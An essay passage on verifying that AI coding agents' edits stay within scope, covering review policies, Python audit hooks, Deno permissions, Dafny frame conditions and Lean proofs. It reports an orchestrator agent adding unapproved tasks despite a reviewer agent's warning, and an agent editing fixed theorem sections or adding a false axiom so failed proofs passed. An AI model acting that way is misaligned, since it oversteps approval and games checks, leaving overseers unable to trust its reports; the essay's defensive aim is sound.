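Some existing tools already lower the confidence level of their findings in this way. Prune looks for unused code in JavaScript and TypeScript projects. According to its *Limitations* documentation page, it checks each file for `eval`, `Function`, `require` and `import()`. If it finds any of them, it downgrades its findings about unused functions and variables in that file to "review". A lot of older JavaScript routinely loads modules with `require`, so whole projects could end up marked "review".

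The condition is also too narrow in one respect. Prune doesn't work out which files a computed import can load. If a program loads its components only by a name it builds at runtime, Prune lists the components' files as unused, and the documentation mentions no downgrade for that kind of finding. The warning appears on the file that contains the import, but the wrong result is about the component files. A scope check could make the same mistake if `round_total` loads its module by a computed name and the agent edits one of the modules in `billing/rounding`, because the edited file may contain nothing dynamic. The check has to search the rest of the program for computed names that could lead to the edited file.

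If Prune can't parse a file, it searches the text for patterns instead, which may miss some declarations, according to its documentation. That is reasonable for a tool that suggests code to delete, but in a scope check a missed declaration could result in a clean report.

Warnings can have narrower conditions. CGRizz's warning for OPAL, for instance, isn't triggered by reflection with a fixed class name. *Understanding and Analyzing Java Reflection* (2017) describes SOLAR, which identifies the reflective calls it has resolved unsoundly or imprecisely. Besides the test on eight new applications, *Agentic Root Cause Reasoning and Localization of Unsoundness in Static Call Graph* gives an estimate from a larger set of programs. Warnings learned from some of these programs covered an average of 74% of the missing calls in the others for WALA, 82% for Soot and 92% for OPAL. The WALA result varied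 a lot with the choice of programs, with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. Some warnings were also placed too broadly. One about unmodelled native code could appear whenever the tool couldn't determine what kind of object a method was called on, even if native code wasn't the cause.

Even good conditions will miss cases. The rule that Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski tested withdrew only about half of the wrong verdicts in asciinema. But their tool's handling of the results is worth copying. An "unknown" verdict never hides a security warning from reviewers, and the rule can weaken only reassuring verdicts.

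The agent shouldn't decide when the result is "unknown". Hossen (2026), in *When the Approved File Is Unchanged*, asked Codex CLI and Claude Code to write approval records that had room for only one file, and to report if the approved task depended on more than one. The agents reported this in 44 of 48 runs on tasks that depended on several files, but also in 15 of 16 runs on a task that needed only one, so their answers hardly distinguished the two kinds of task.

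*AgentAssay* (2026) uses three results for a different problem, testing agents whose behaviour varies from run to run. Suppose an agent must succeed at least 85% of the time and succeeds in 45 of 50 runs. Its true success rate could plausibly be between 79% and 96%, so the result is "inconclusive". With 180 successes in 200 runs, the lower end of the range rises to just above 85% and the agent passes. Repeating a changed-symbol check doesn't help because it gives the same answer every time, so the maintainer needs a different kind of evidence, such as a recording of the running program.

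### Block, escalate or allow

A team also has to decide what happens to a change marked "unknown". It can block the change until someone resolves the uncertainty, send it to a person for review, or allow it and perhaps keep a record.

To continue the invented example, suppose the better check marks 200 of its 885 clean reports as "unknown", including 24 of the 30 that are wrong. Of the 685 changes still marked "within scope", 6 (0.9%) exceed it.

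| Policy on "unknown" | Violations accepted unread | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | 30 | None at first |
| Escalate | 6 | A person reads 200 changes, 176 of them harmless |
| Block | 6 | 176 harmless changes stop until someone resolves them |

At 15 minutes each, the 200 reviews would take 50 hours. That might be worthwhile if the reviewers recognize the 24 violations among them. But if the conditions were unrelated to the real violations, the 200 "unknown" results would contain only about 7 of the 30, and 3.4% of the remaining clean reports would still be wrong. In a codebase full of plug-ins and computed names, the check might mark 700 changes as "unknown". Escalating all of them would take 175 hours, and people would have to review nearly every change.

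Blocking is the safest policy in theory, but the second trial showed that it can stop about half of all runs. Claim Plane takes a similar approach and refuses any write that an agent hasn't declared. It also refuses to widen a declared range just because the agent missed it by a few lines, because Nikolaev says widening it would silently change the authorization policy. In the second trial's paper, Nikolaev concludes that such a system needs a way to amend the permission that can distinguish a legitimate need for more scope from an unauthorized expansion. That distinction is hard to automate because it is close to the question the check was supposed to answer. Without a quick way to amend permissions, people will probably declare broad scopes from the start, which would make a clean report less informative.

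Escalation depends on reviewers having time to read the changes. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of about 200 developers, half required additional human review for high-risk changes. But 69% agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up with agent-generated code, and 55% found large or multi-file changes difficult to review.

Hossen's data give a rough idea of how many extra approval requests a wider check creates. Approval for a deployment typically covers one file, but the deployment also reads others, such as settings and scripts. Hossen examined 5,251 ordinary commits in 20 public repositories. A check on every file the approved run reads would have triggered a new request for 542 of them, about one in ten. A check on the approved file alone would have triggered 246 requests and missed the other 296 commits, which left that file untouched but changed others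 that the run reads.

That seems manageable on average, but the rate varies widely. For policy rules, the wider check would have triggered a request on 20 of 1,034 commits, and for small reusable steps in build workflows, on 131 of 277. One repository accounted for 130 of the 296 missed changes. Hossen also counted any change to a file's contents, so some of the requests would have been about edits that didn't affect the deployment.

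*A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* gives examples of escalation going wrong. In one project, the file check stopped the work twice because of the cloud-sync program. Each time, the work resumed under the authors' order to continue without asking at each step. Both alarms were false, so the order was understandable, but it also weakened the response to any real alarm.

In another project, the orchestrator asked whether to keep a chapter's original figures or replace them with openly licensed ones. The authors replied with a request to redo "the changes related to the author, etc." The orchestrator took this as consent and added four tasks to the approved list. A reviewing agent warned that nobody had approved them, but the orchestrator edited the tasks and went ahead within two minutes. The authors later had the replacement reversed. An agent that escalates a decision should therefore ask about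 one specific change and treat an unclear answer as no.

Allowing "unknown" changes and logging them has no immediate downside, but the log helps only if somebody reads it. In the same project, the executor noted during four tasks that a chapter's text never referred to two of its figures. The orchestrator copied the note into the log each time, but nobody acted on it until the authors read the chapter.

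Most teams would do better to choose a policy by the harm a mistake could cause. Meta's RADAR system, which approves some code changes without the usual human review, works roughly like this. According to *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026), it first excludes certain categories of code, including code subject to the US law on financial reporting. For changes written by people, its default threshold then admits only the 5% with the lowest predicted risk, and a language model also reviews the code. An approved change can ship before someone reviews it. On the billing service, when the result is "unknown", the check could block a change that might reach `issue_refund`, send one that affects invoices to a reviewer, and allow one that concerns an internal report but log it. The check would need some idea of what the change might reach, so this works best with a broad list of files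 that count as close to refunds.

### The governable consensus layer

The earlier example of a connector that reuses a broad credential comes from *Position* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026), which proposes blocking uncertain changes more selectively. The paper argues that people and coding agents need a "governable consensus layer", a shared record of what a project has committed to. Each commitment in the record links to the code that implements it, the evidence for it and the person who accepted it.

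In the example, the recorded commitment requires credentials that cover a single task, but lets two named connectors keep using the old, broad ones for a limited time. The agent, working from an outdated branch, adds a third connector, which passes its tests. In the more detailed version, this connector gets its credential from a component that the program loads dynamically. Static analysis can't show whether the deployed program will load the new component or the old one. A recording of an earlier run suggests it will load the old one, but that run used a previous version of the code.

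Under the proposed rule, the system marks the credential lookup as "unobservable" and the recording as out of date, and blocks the change by default. To settle the question, the team could log where the credential comes from, or have the current version attempt an action that its task doesn't permit. Someone with the authority could also reject the change, grant a temporary exception, or ask for a new version based on the current branch.

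Blocking by default seems right for credentials, where one mistake can give access to a whole workspace. Wang and colleagues would also limit the burden by applying the process only to changes with wider consequences, such as changes to access policy or to an interface that other software uses. Local edits would go through ordinary review and tests. But somebody has to sort the changes first and could misjudge them, since the connector also looked like a local edit.

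The credential rule is still a design. Wang and colleagues have built a review system called Consensus Control, but the part that works out what a code change means for the project's commitments can only handle replacing one Python import with another. In August 2026, ten experienced researchers and developers used the system on their own projects for three days. They said they understood agents' changes more clearly and quickly, but in a questionnaire none agreed that using the system took less mental effort than their usual workflow.

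The same ten people then reviewed two written cases in three different formats, giving 60 answers. None of them proposed approving a change that needed more work. The only two errors came from one person who apparently misread a label, so no format showed a real advantage. The cases presented the relevant facts in short summaries, and neither was about credentials. The study therefore didn't test whether the system would detect an unresolved credential lookup, or how often the rule would block harmless changes.

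### The case for a narrow check

A maintainer could reasonably object that these requirements are too strict for a simple tool. Many violations are obvious, like the unrequested edit to `format_total`, which a changed-symbol check finds every time. The file comparisons in *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* also find obvious violations, though the researchers had to inspect some changes to non-code files by hand because running code can alter them by accident.

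Problems with dynamic features may also be rare. *A Study of Single Statement Bugs Involving Dynamic Language Features* (2022) examined 104,337 single-statement bugs in 2,024 Java projects and found only 139 that involved dynamic features. This is mildly reassuring, but the researchers didn't have a complete list of such features. The refund rule also might not count as a single-statement bug, since each line did what its author intended.

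The better argument for a narrow check is that it helps reviewers decide where to look. In the invented example, the better check flags 115 changes, and 70 of them exceed their scope. A reviewer who picked 115 changes at random would find about 11 or 12 violations. Even the weak check, which flags 65 changes and catches 20 violations, finds about three times as many as random selection would. In the developer survey, 51% found it difficult to spot problems in plausible-looking code, so a list of unexpected functions would give them somewhere to start. *Rasoi* (2026) describes a tool with a similar purpose. It shows how much of a program's structure an agent's edit touched, so a developer can judge whether the edit stayed within the expected scope.

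This benefit depends on what reviewers do with the clean reports. Suppose that before the team adopted the weak check, its reviewers read every change and caught 50 of the 100 violations. If they now read only the flagged changes, they catch at most 20. The team would have been better off without the check, even though its reports about the edited symbols were all true.

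## What a verified semantic boundary requires

The maintainer of the billing service wants to know that refunds still work as before, and a report about edited symbols can't establish that, even if it is true. A verified semantic boundary could. This is a stated limit on what a change may make the program do, backed by proof or enforcement under listed assumptions. It has four parts:

- the property that must hold
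- the program and environment it covers
- the assumptions it depends on
- the mechanism that proves or enforces it

### The invoice task as a property

A first attempt at stating the maintainer's "change nothing else" as a property might be: "For all valid inputs, `issue_refund` returns the same result as before." But `issue_refund` has no return statement, so it returns `None` whatever it does. The string version of `round_total`, which let someone refund a payment twice, would satisfy this property. A useful version has to name the effects:

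> If the old and new services have handled the same requests so far, then for every payment and every refund amount in whole cents, both send the same amount to the same customer, and either both mark the payment as refunded or neither does.

The string version breaks this property because only the old service marks the payment. The property needs its opening condition because the refund rule takes effect only after a process has rounded its first invoice. The property doesn't cover a refund of 10.125, which even the correct fix changes, so the maintainer has to decide separately whether to allow the extra cent.

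| Part | For the invoice task |
|---|---|
| Property | The statement above |
| Program and environment | The two commits, the Python version, the installed libraries and the production settings |
| Assumptions | The payment gateway treats identical requests identically, and no other program changes the database during a request |
| Mechanism | A proof, or a restriction that the running program can't bypass |

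A verified boundary has to cover the environment, which is easy to forget. If the production settings specify a different rounding module from the repository's settings, a correct proof about the repository's version doesn't apply to the service customers use.

### Running both versions

The simplest way to look for a broken property is to run both versions and compare them. A tool checks out the two commits, installs the same libraries for each and sends both versions the same requests. A fake gateway records each refund instead of paying it. The clock and any random numbers also have to match, or the tool will report differences that the edit didn't cause.

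The tool can also compare what the two programs loaded. Reading `sys.modules` before and after a call takes only a few lines:

```python
before = set(sys.modules)
round_total(Decimal("10.125"))
print(sorted(set(sys.modules) - before))
```

In the refund rule example, the old version's list includes `half_even` and the new version's includes `half_up`. Python has already resolved the name, so it doesn't matter how the program computed it.

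Comparing a web service's route tables before and after the agent's edit finds pages with computed addresses. But if the agent removes a login requirement by swapping two decorator lines, the address and the function's name usually stay the same. To find that change, the tool has to request the page without logging in.

A single difference between the two versions refutes the property and gives the maintainer an example to investigate. Matching results are much weaker evidence. Suppose 3,000 randomly chosen refunds all match. If the versions differed on 0.1% of such refunds, this would happen only about 5% of the time, so the true rate is probably below 0.1%. A shop with 50,000 refunds a month could still have nearly 50 wrong ones each month. The estimate also holds only if the test refunds resemble the real ones.

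A tool can try every input if there are few enough. There are a million whole-cent amounts up to 10,000.00, and a computer can run `round_total` on all of them in seconds. This is effectively a proof for those amounts in that environment. But `issue_refund` also depends on the payment's total. If that total also has a million possible values, there are a trillion combinations, and testing them at a million a second would take more than eleven days. Even then, the tool would have covered only one starting state of the process.

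In Dristi and Dwyer's tests, models changed a program's behaviour about as often when simplifying it as when making it faster, roughly 26% of the time in both cases. A team that runs the comparison only on complicated edits to save effort could therefore miss changes in behaviour.

Researchers don't always mean the same thing by "equivalent". *From Reading Code to Reading Spec* (2026) describes a system in which a language model writes a natural-language specification of existing code. To check that the specification is complete enough, the system rebuilds the code from it and compares the result with the original. The paper first defines equivalence as the same output on every input, then relaxes this to require only that the rebuilt code pass the tests that the original passes. The relaxed definition is practical, but if no test repeats a refund, rebuilt code that allows double refunds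 could still count as equivalent.

Some programs are hard to run, for example because part of the repository is missing or a library is proprietary. For these, *Functionally Equivalent or Not?* (2026) presents FEAgent, which relies partly on a language model's predictions of what the code would do. It defines equivalence for a stated set of inputs, observable effects and environment assumptions, much like the first three parts of a boundary. Each predicted difference must come with a concrete input and the output that would differ. Fixed rules then choose between "equivalent", "inequivalent" and "unclear", so the model can't approve its own evidence.

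According to the paper, this can't prove equivalence for every input. The predictions may also be unreliable. *LLMs are Brittle to Simple Code Transformations* (2025) found that simple changes to a program could disrupt models' judgments of equivalence, although it tested only models from 2025 or earlier.

FEAgent also doesn't determine whether a change was permitted. If a patch adds behaviour, FEAgent labels it a candidate extension, because calling it an improvement would require knowing the intent of the task.

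### Restricting what the program can do

Comparing versions leaves the untested inputs open. Enforcement covers those too, because it stops the running program from doing certain things whatever the input.

Python has offered audit hooks since version 3.8. A hook is a function that Python calls when particular operations occur, such as opening a file, connecting to a network address or running a module's top-level code. The hook can log the operation or raise an exception to stop it. This one allows only approved rounding modules to load:

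```python
APPROVED = ("__init__.py", "half_even.py")

def check(event, args):
    if event == "exec":
        path = args[0].co_filename
        if "/billing/rounding/" in path and not path.endswith(APPROVED):
            raise RuntimeError(f"{path} is not approved")

sys.addaudithook(check)
```

After the agent switched to `half_up`, the first invoice would fail with this error, before the module could add its refund rule. The maintainer would then have a reason to read `half_up.py`. Because failed invoices are a serious drawback, a team would probably run the hook on a test server first, or only log the event in production.

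The hook works here because loading a module triggers an event, but many other actions don't. *Python Runtime Audit Hooks* (Dower, 2018), the proposal that introduced the feature, specifies that normal function calls don't trigger the `exec` event. Adding a rule to an existing list triggers no event either. How much of a refund a hook can read depends on how the program sends it. The event for a network connection includes only the address, but the event for a request made with Python's `urllib` also includes the data, so a hook could read the amount. It would still need a rule to determine whether 10.13 or 10.15 is correct.

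The documentation of Python's *sys* module also warns that hooks "are not suitable for implementing a 'sandbox'", since malicious code can easily disable or bypass them. That matters less for well-meant edits, but a C library can open a file or a connection without going through Python, and then no hook runs. Dower notes that every past attempt to sandbox the standard version of Python failed, largely because ordinary programs need the same features that a sandbox would have to remove. For example, importing a module from source requires compiling text into code.

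Dower's proposal includes a second type of hook, which controls how Python opens files it is about to run. A company has to install it from C code. The hook could compare each file with a fingerprint of the reviewed version and refuse any that differ. This would cover generated and Git-ignored files that never appeared in the diff, but not code that the program builds as a string and passes to `exec`.

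The JavaScript runtime Deno has restrictions built in. According to Deno's *Security and permissions* page, a program can't read files, use the network or start other programs unless someone allows it. The option `--allow-net=gateway.example.com`, for example, permits connections to that address and no other. Three details limit how far this helps with scope:

- All code on the same thread has the same permissions. A developer can't deny network access to the rounding code while allowing it for the refund code, unless one of them moves to a separate worker with its own permissions.
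- Deno checks permissions when a program imports a module through a computed name, but not when the name is a fixed string. The refund rule example gives the name as a fixed string, so a JavaScript version of that code would load `half_up` without a check. If the code read the name from a settings file instead, Deno would check whether the program may load that module.
- If the program may start other programs, those run outside its restrictions. The same applies to native libraries.

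Deno can also log each use of a permission, along with the function calls that led to it. Comparing the logs from before and after an edit could show that `round_total` now reads a file it never read before.

Restricting credentials may be more useful for the billing service than restricting modules. The team could run invoices and refunds as separate processes and give the invoice process a gateway key that can't send refunds. Then no edit to the invoice code could make that process send a refund. But enforcement limits only the kinds of effect a program can have, not whether those effects are correct. The refund process needs a key that can send refunds, so it could still send 10.15 instead of 10.13.

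A team can reduce this problem by enforcing a rule closer to the property itself. If the gateway rejected any refund that would bring the total refunded above the original payment, it would refuse a second full refund, whatever type `round_total` returns. It would still accept a partial refund two cents too high. Permissions that are acceptable separately can also be unsafe together. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes an agent that may select an unreviewed program or redirect customer traffic, but must not do both without a review.

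### Proving that nothing else changes

A proof can cover every input without stopping the program, but it has to start from a precise statement of what stays the same. A tutorial for OpenJML, a verification tool for Java, shows why that statement is hard to write. A class has two counters, and the specification of `increment1()` requires it to raise the first counter by one. A test method calls it and then asserts that the second counter still has its old value. The code of `increment1()` doesn't touch the second counter, but the verifier can't prove the assertion because it uses only the method's specification, which doesn't mention that counter. A developer could add "the second counter is unchanged", but would then have to do the same for every other variable in the program.

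In *"And nothing else"*, Borgida, Mylopoulos and Reiter say the cause is the inability to state that a procedure "changes nothing else (unless otherwise explicitly stated)". They connect it to the frame problem, an older problem in artificial intelligence of describing an action without listing everything it leaves alone. Their journal article on the subject is *On the frame problem in procedure specifications* (1995). The maintainer's "change nothing else" is the same kind of statement, and it is just as hard to spell out fact by fact.

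The usual solution is a frame condition, which lists what a procedure may change and forbids everything else. Dafny, a programming language with built-in specifications and a verifier, writes this as a `modifies` clause:

```dafny
class Payment {
  var total: int
  var refunded: bool

  method MarkRefunded()
    modifies this
    ensures refunded
  {
    refunded := true;
  }
}
```

The `ensures` line states what is true after the method runs. The `modifies` line lets the method change this payment but no other existing object. According to Dafny's FAQ, the method may also create new objects and change those. The specification would still accept a method that also set `total` to zero, because the `modifies` line covers all the payment's fields and the `ensures` line mentions only one. Adding `ensures total == old(total)` rules this out.

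A frame condition, which states what a function may change, would have exposed the refund rule. `round_total` should return a number and change nothing, so its frame is empty. But when `round_total` loads the new `half_up` module, the module adds an entry to a list that belongs to the refund code. That breaks the frame condition even though the rounded amount is correct.

### Proving two versions equivalent

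Frame conditions show what a function leaves alone. To show that its results are the same, a proof has to compare the two versions. The rounding fix is small enough to do this completely. To keep the arithmetic simple, write each amount as a whole number of tenths of a cent, so that 10.125 becomes 10125. Both functions return whole cents:

```dafny
function OldRound(n: nat): nat {
  var q := n / 10;
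  var r := n % 10;
  if r < 5 || (r == 5 && q % 2 == 0) then q else q + 1
}

function NewRound(n: nat): nat {
  var q := n / 10;
  var r := n % 10;
  if r < 5 then q else q + 1
}

lemma SameUnlessHalf(n: nat)
  requires n % 10 != 5
  ensures OldRound(n) == NewRound(n)
{}
```

Here `q` is the number of complete cents and `r` is the remainder, from 0 to 9. There are three cases:

1. If `r` is less than 5, both functions return `q`.
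2. If `r` is greater than 5, both return `q + 1`.
3. If `r` is exactly 5, the new function returns `q + 1`. The old one returns `q` if `q` is even and `q + 1` if it is odd.

The results therefore differ only when the amount is an even number of cents plus exactly half a cent, where the new result is one cent higher. For 10125, `q` is 1012, so the old function returns 1012 and the new one returns 1013. These three cases cover every amount. The lemma states the claim for amounts that aren't exact halves, and its empty braces mean the verifier gets no hints.

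A whole-cent amount has a remainder of 0, so both functions return the same number. The text of `issue_refund` is unchanged, so it compares the same rounded amount with `payment.total` and sends the same refund, provided that `round_total` changes nothing else. That is the property the maintainer wanted. The string version fails at the first step because it returns a different value, and the refund rule fails on the frame condition.

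However, the proof covers two short Dafny functions, and the service runs Python. The functions use the type `nat` to exclude negative numbers because the new function's formula would round −10.125 to −10.12, while Python's `ROUND_HALF_UP` gives −10.13. Someone has to check that the model matches the real code, or list the match as an assumption.

### Regression verification

Regression verification tries to automate proofs like this one for successive versions of a program. *Partial Contracts Suffice* (Charalambous, Menezes and colleagues, 2026) credits Godlin and Strichman's Regression Verification Tool (RVT) with pioneering the modular approach, which checks one pair of functions at a time. Once RVT has proved that two versions of a function are equivalent, it replaces both with a single unknown function, assuming only that equal inputs give equal results.

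For example, suppose the agent renames a variable in `format_total` and leaves `round_total` alone. RVT's method would treat `round_total` as an unknown function, R. Both versions of `format_total` then put R(amount) into a line of text with the currency, so they must produce the same text whatever R does, and the proof doesn't depend on how rounding works.

This doesn't work for the rounding fix, because the two versions of `round_total` aren't equivalent. Another tool, SymDiff, uses a relational summary, which is a single statement that relates the inputs and outputs of both versions. For `round_total`, the summary would state that the results match, except that when an amount is an even number of cents plus exactly half a cent, the new version returns one cent more. The proof for `issue_refund` can use this summary instead of the code of either version.

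Charalambous and colleagues distinguish three kinds of equivalence:

| Kind | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Full | Both versions finish on the same inputs and always give the same results |
| Partial | The results match on every input for which the old version finishes |
| Conditional | The results match wherever the old version satisfied a chosen property |

Full equivalence is too strict for a bug fix, because the fixed version must differ from the old one somewhere. Conditional equivalence allows this difference, but it doesn't show that the fix is right, because the new version may do anything where the old one was wrong. If the chosen property covers everything except exact halves, a `round_total` that returned zero for 10.125 would pass. The maintainer needs a second property requiring exact halves to round up.

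The method in *Partial Contracts Suffice* compares only what a caller uses. In one example, written in C, the function `shrink` should make a box smaller but forgets to reduce its height. The agent or developer fixes this. One caller, `usable_width`, reads only the width. Checking whether the two versions of `shrink` are equivalent would flag the fix itself. The tool instead does the following:

1. A language model proposes a contract for the old version. Here the contract says that `shrink` may change the width and the height, and that the new width is the old width minus 2. It doesn't say what the new height is.
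2. A verifier checks that the old version obeys the contract, and rejects the contract if it doesn't.
3. The verifier replaces the old version with the contract, gives the new version the same unknown input and compares the widths.

The widths match, so the fix can't affect this caller. A wrong guess by the model in step 1 can make the proof fail but can't produce a false proof, because the verifier uses only contracts it has checked.

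The researchers tested the comparison on a benchmark of 272 pairs of C programs that other researchers had labelled as equivalent or not. The tool didn't prove equivalence for any pair that really differed, and it found nine pairs that had been wrongly labelled as equivalent. This is good evidence that its proofs are reliable, although it couldn't determine whether some pairs were equivalent.

The guarantee covers only inputs on which both versions finish, so it wouldn't catch an edit that makes `shrink` run forever. It also assumes that the verifier is correct and that the check on what a function may change is sound, including when two names refer to the same memory.

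### What a proof costs

Somebody has to write the specifications. The study by Charalambous and colleagues includes a parser for X.509 certificates, which computers use to prove their identity. The parser has just over 1,000 lines, and its developers spent five months verifying it by hand. Language models can now do part of this work. Three models wrote contracts for 51 small C programs, and the verifier accepted each model's contracts for 36 to 40 of them. On six functions from the X.509 parser, two models succeeded with five and the third with three. These contracts were partial, so the results are only loosely comparable to five months of full verification.

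A verifier can't try every possible number of times a loop might repeat, so it needs an invariant, a statement that is true before the loop and after each pass. For a loop that adds up an invoice, the invariant might be that `total` equals the sum of the lines read so far. By Rice's theorem, no tool can do this reasoning automatically for every program. Dafny treats any local variable that a loop doesn't assign to as unchanged. But it treats all objects in memory as one variable, so a loop that changes one payment may need an invariant about what happens to the rest. In the tests on small C programs, 20 of the 153 attempts ended without a verdict, mostly because of timeouts, and the failures were concentrated in programs with difficult arrays and loops.

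Library code also makes verification harder, because a proof about `round_total` depends on what Python's `Decimal` does. A team can verify the library, which is rarely practical, or assume that it follows its documentation. For functions far down the chain of calls, Charalambous and colleagues instead have the tool assume that each function can return anything and change anything it can reach. This keeps the proof sound, but the tool may fail to prove an equivalence that holds.

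Dynamic features are the hardest case. If `round_total` gets the name of its rounding module from a web request, the verifier has no particular function to check. The developer could rewrite the code to avoid reflection, or restrict the name to a short list of modules and prove the property for each one.

Enforcement can provide the limit. Suppose the team proves the property assuming that only `half_even` can load, and the audit hook enforces that assumption by stopping the service from running any other rounding module. If the agent switches to `half_up`, the team has to extend the proof before approving the module. Combining proof and enforcement this way seems more realistic than proving a property of a whole Python service.

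### When a checked proof is about the wrong thing

Even with a proof checker, unchanged text doesn't guarantee unchanged meaning. Lean, for example, is a language for writing programs and proofs, with a small program that checks the proofs. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) had three coding agents work through CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 Lean problems. For each problem, an agent writes a specification and a program, then proves that the specification matches a reference and that the program is correct.

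Each file had sections that the agent was not allowed to change, but in early runs OpenHands with the model Kimi K2.5 often edited them. For example, it added an extra condition to a theorem it had to prove, or rewrote a fixed specification. Some of these edits turned failed attempts into reported successes. The researchers therefore added a check for this agent that tested whether the fixed sections were unchanged, which is much like testing whether every edit is in the authorized set. The check also tested whether the agent had added an axiom or redeclared a fixed signature. If the check failed, it restored the original text and the agent tried again, up to three times.

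An axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof. Suppose the maintainer fixes the statement of a theorem about refunds, and the agent has to supply the proof. The agent gets stuck and adds a placeholder that it means to prove later:

```lean
axiom round_same (n : Nat) : newRound n = oldRound n

theorem refund_same (n : Nat) : newRefund n = oldRefund n := by
  simp [newRefund, oldRefund, round_same]
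```

Lean accepts the theorem, although the axiom is false for 10125. The maintainer's statement hasn't changed, but Lean's acceptance no longer means that it is true. The command `#print axioms` lists the axioms a theorem depends on, so the axiom is easy to find if somebody checks.

Redeclaring a signature can cause a similar problem. If the agent declares another function called `oldRound`, and Lean resolves the name to the new one, the theorem's text stays the same but refers to a different function. Similarly, if an agent adds a helper called `round` to a Python file, `totals.py`, every other function in the file that used Python's built-in `round` now calls the helper. A changed-symbol check would list the new helper but not the functions that call it.

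The reference specifications were a bigger problem than the agents' edits. Sosso and colleagues found arguable errors in 80 of the 161, and the benchmark's authors accepted every finding. In 15 problems, the specification used "P and Q" instead of "if P, then Q". A refund property with this mistake would require every amount to be in whole cents and both versions to pay the same. No program could satisfy it, because some amounts aren't in whole cents.

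The agents often proved programs correct against flawed reference specifications. 81 problems had such flaws, including one with a faulty helper function, and Claude Code certified a program for 34 of them. Each proof was valid, but the specification didn't match the problem.

Some proofs of equivalence were also empty. CLEVER considers two specifications, P and Q, equivalent if every program f that satisfies one also satisfies the other:

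∀f. (∀x. P(f, x)) ↔ (∀x. Q(f, x))

If no program can satisfy P and none can satisfy Q, both sides are false for every f, so the statement is true. Two specifications that ask for different things would then count as equivalent. Claude Code proved two equivalences of this kind. The researchers suggest comparing the specifications input by input, or requiring a program that provably satisfies each one. As a similar safeguard, the tool in *Partial Contracts Suffice* reports the result as inconclusive if a contract's starting condition can never be true.

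When the specifications were sound, the agents did well. In one version of the test, Claude Code with Opus 4.6 wrote its own specifications, proved its programs correct against them, and completed the whole process for 96.2% of the problems. The problems are short single functions, so the result may not extend to a billing service. Still, it suggests that writing the proof is becoming the easier part and that mistakes in the property being proved will matter more.

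Before relying on a property, a maintainer can test it on edits whose effects are already known. The refund property should accept the correct rounding fix and reject both the string version and the module that adds a refund rule. The first attempt at the property, which described what `issue_refund` returns, would fail this test because it accepts all three edits.
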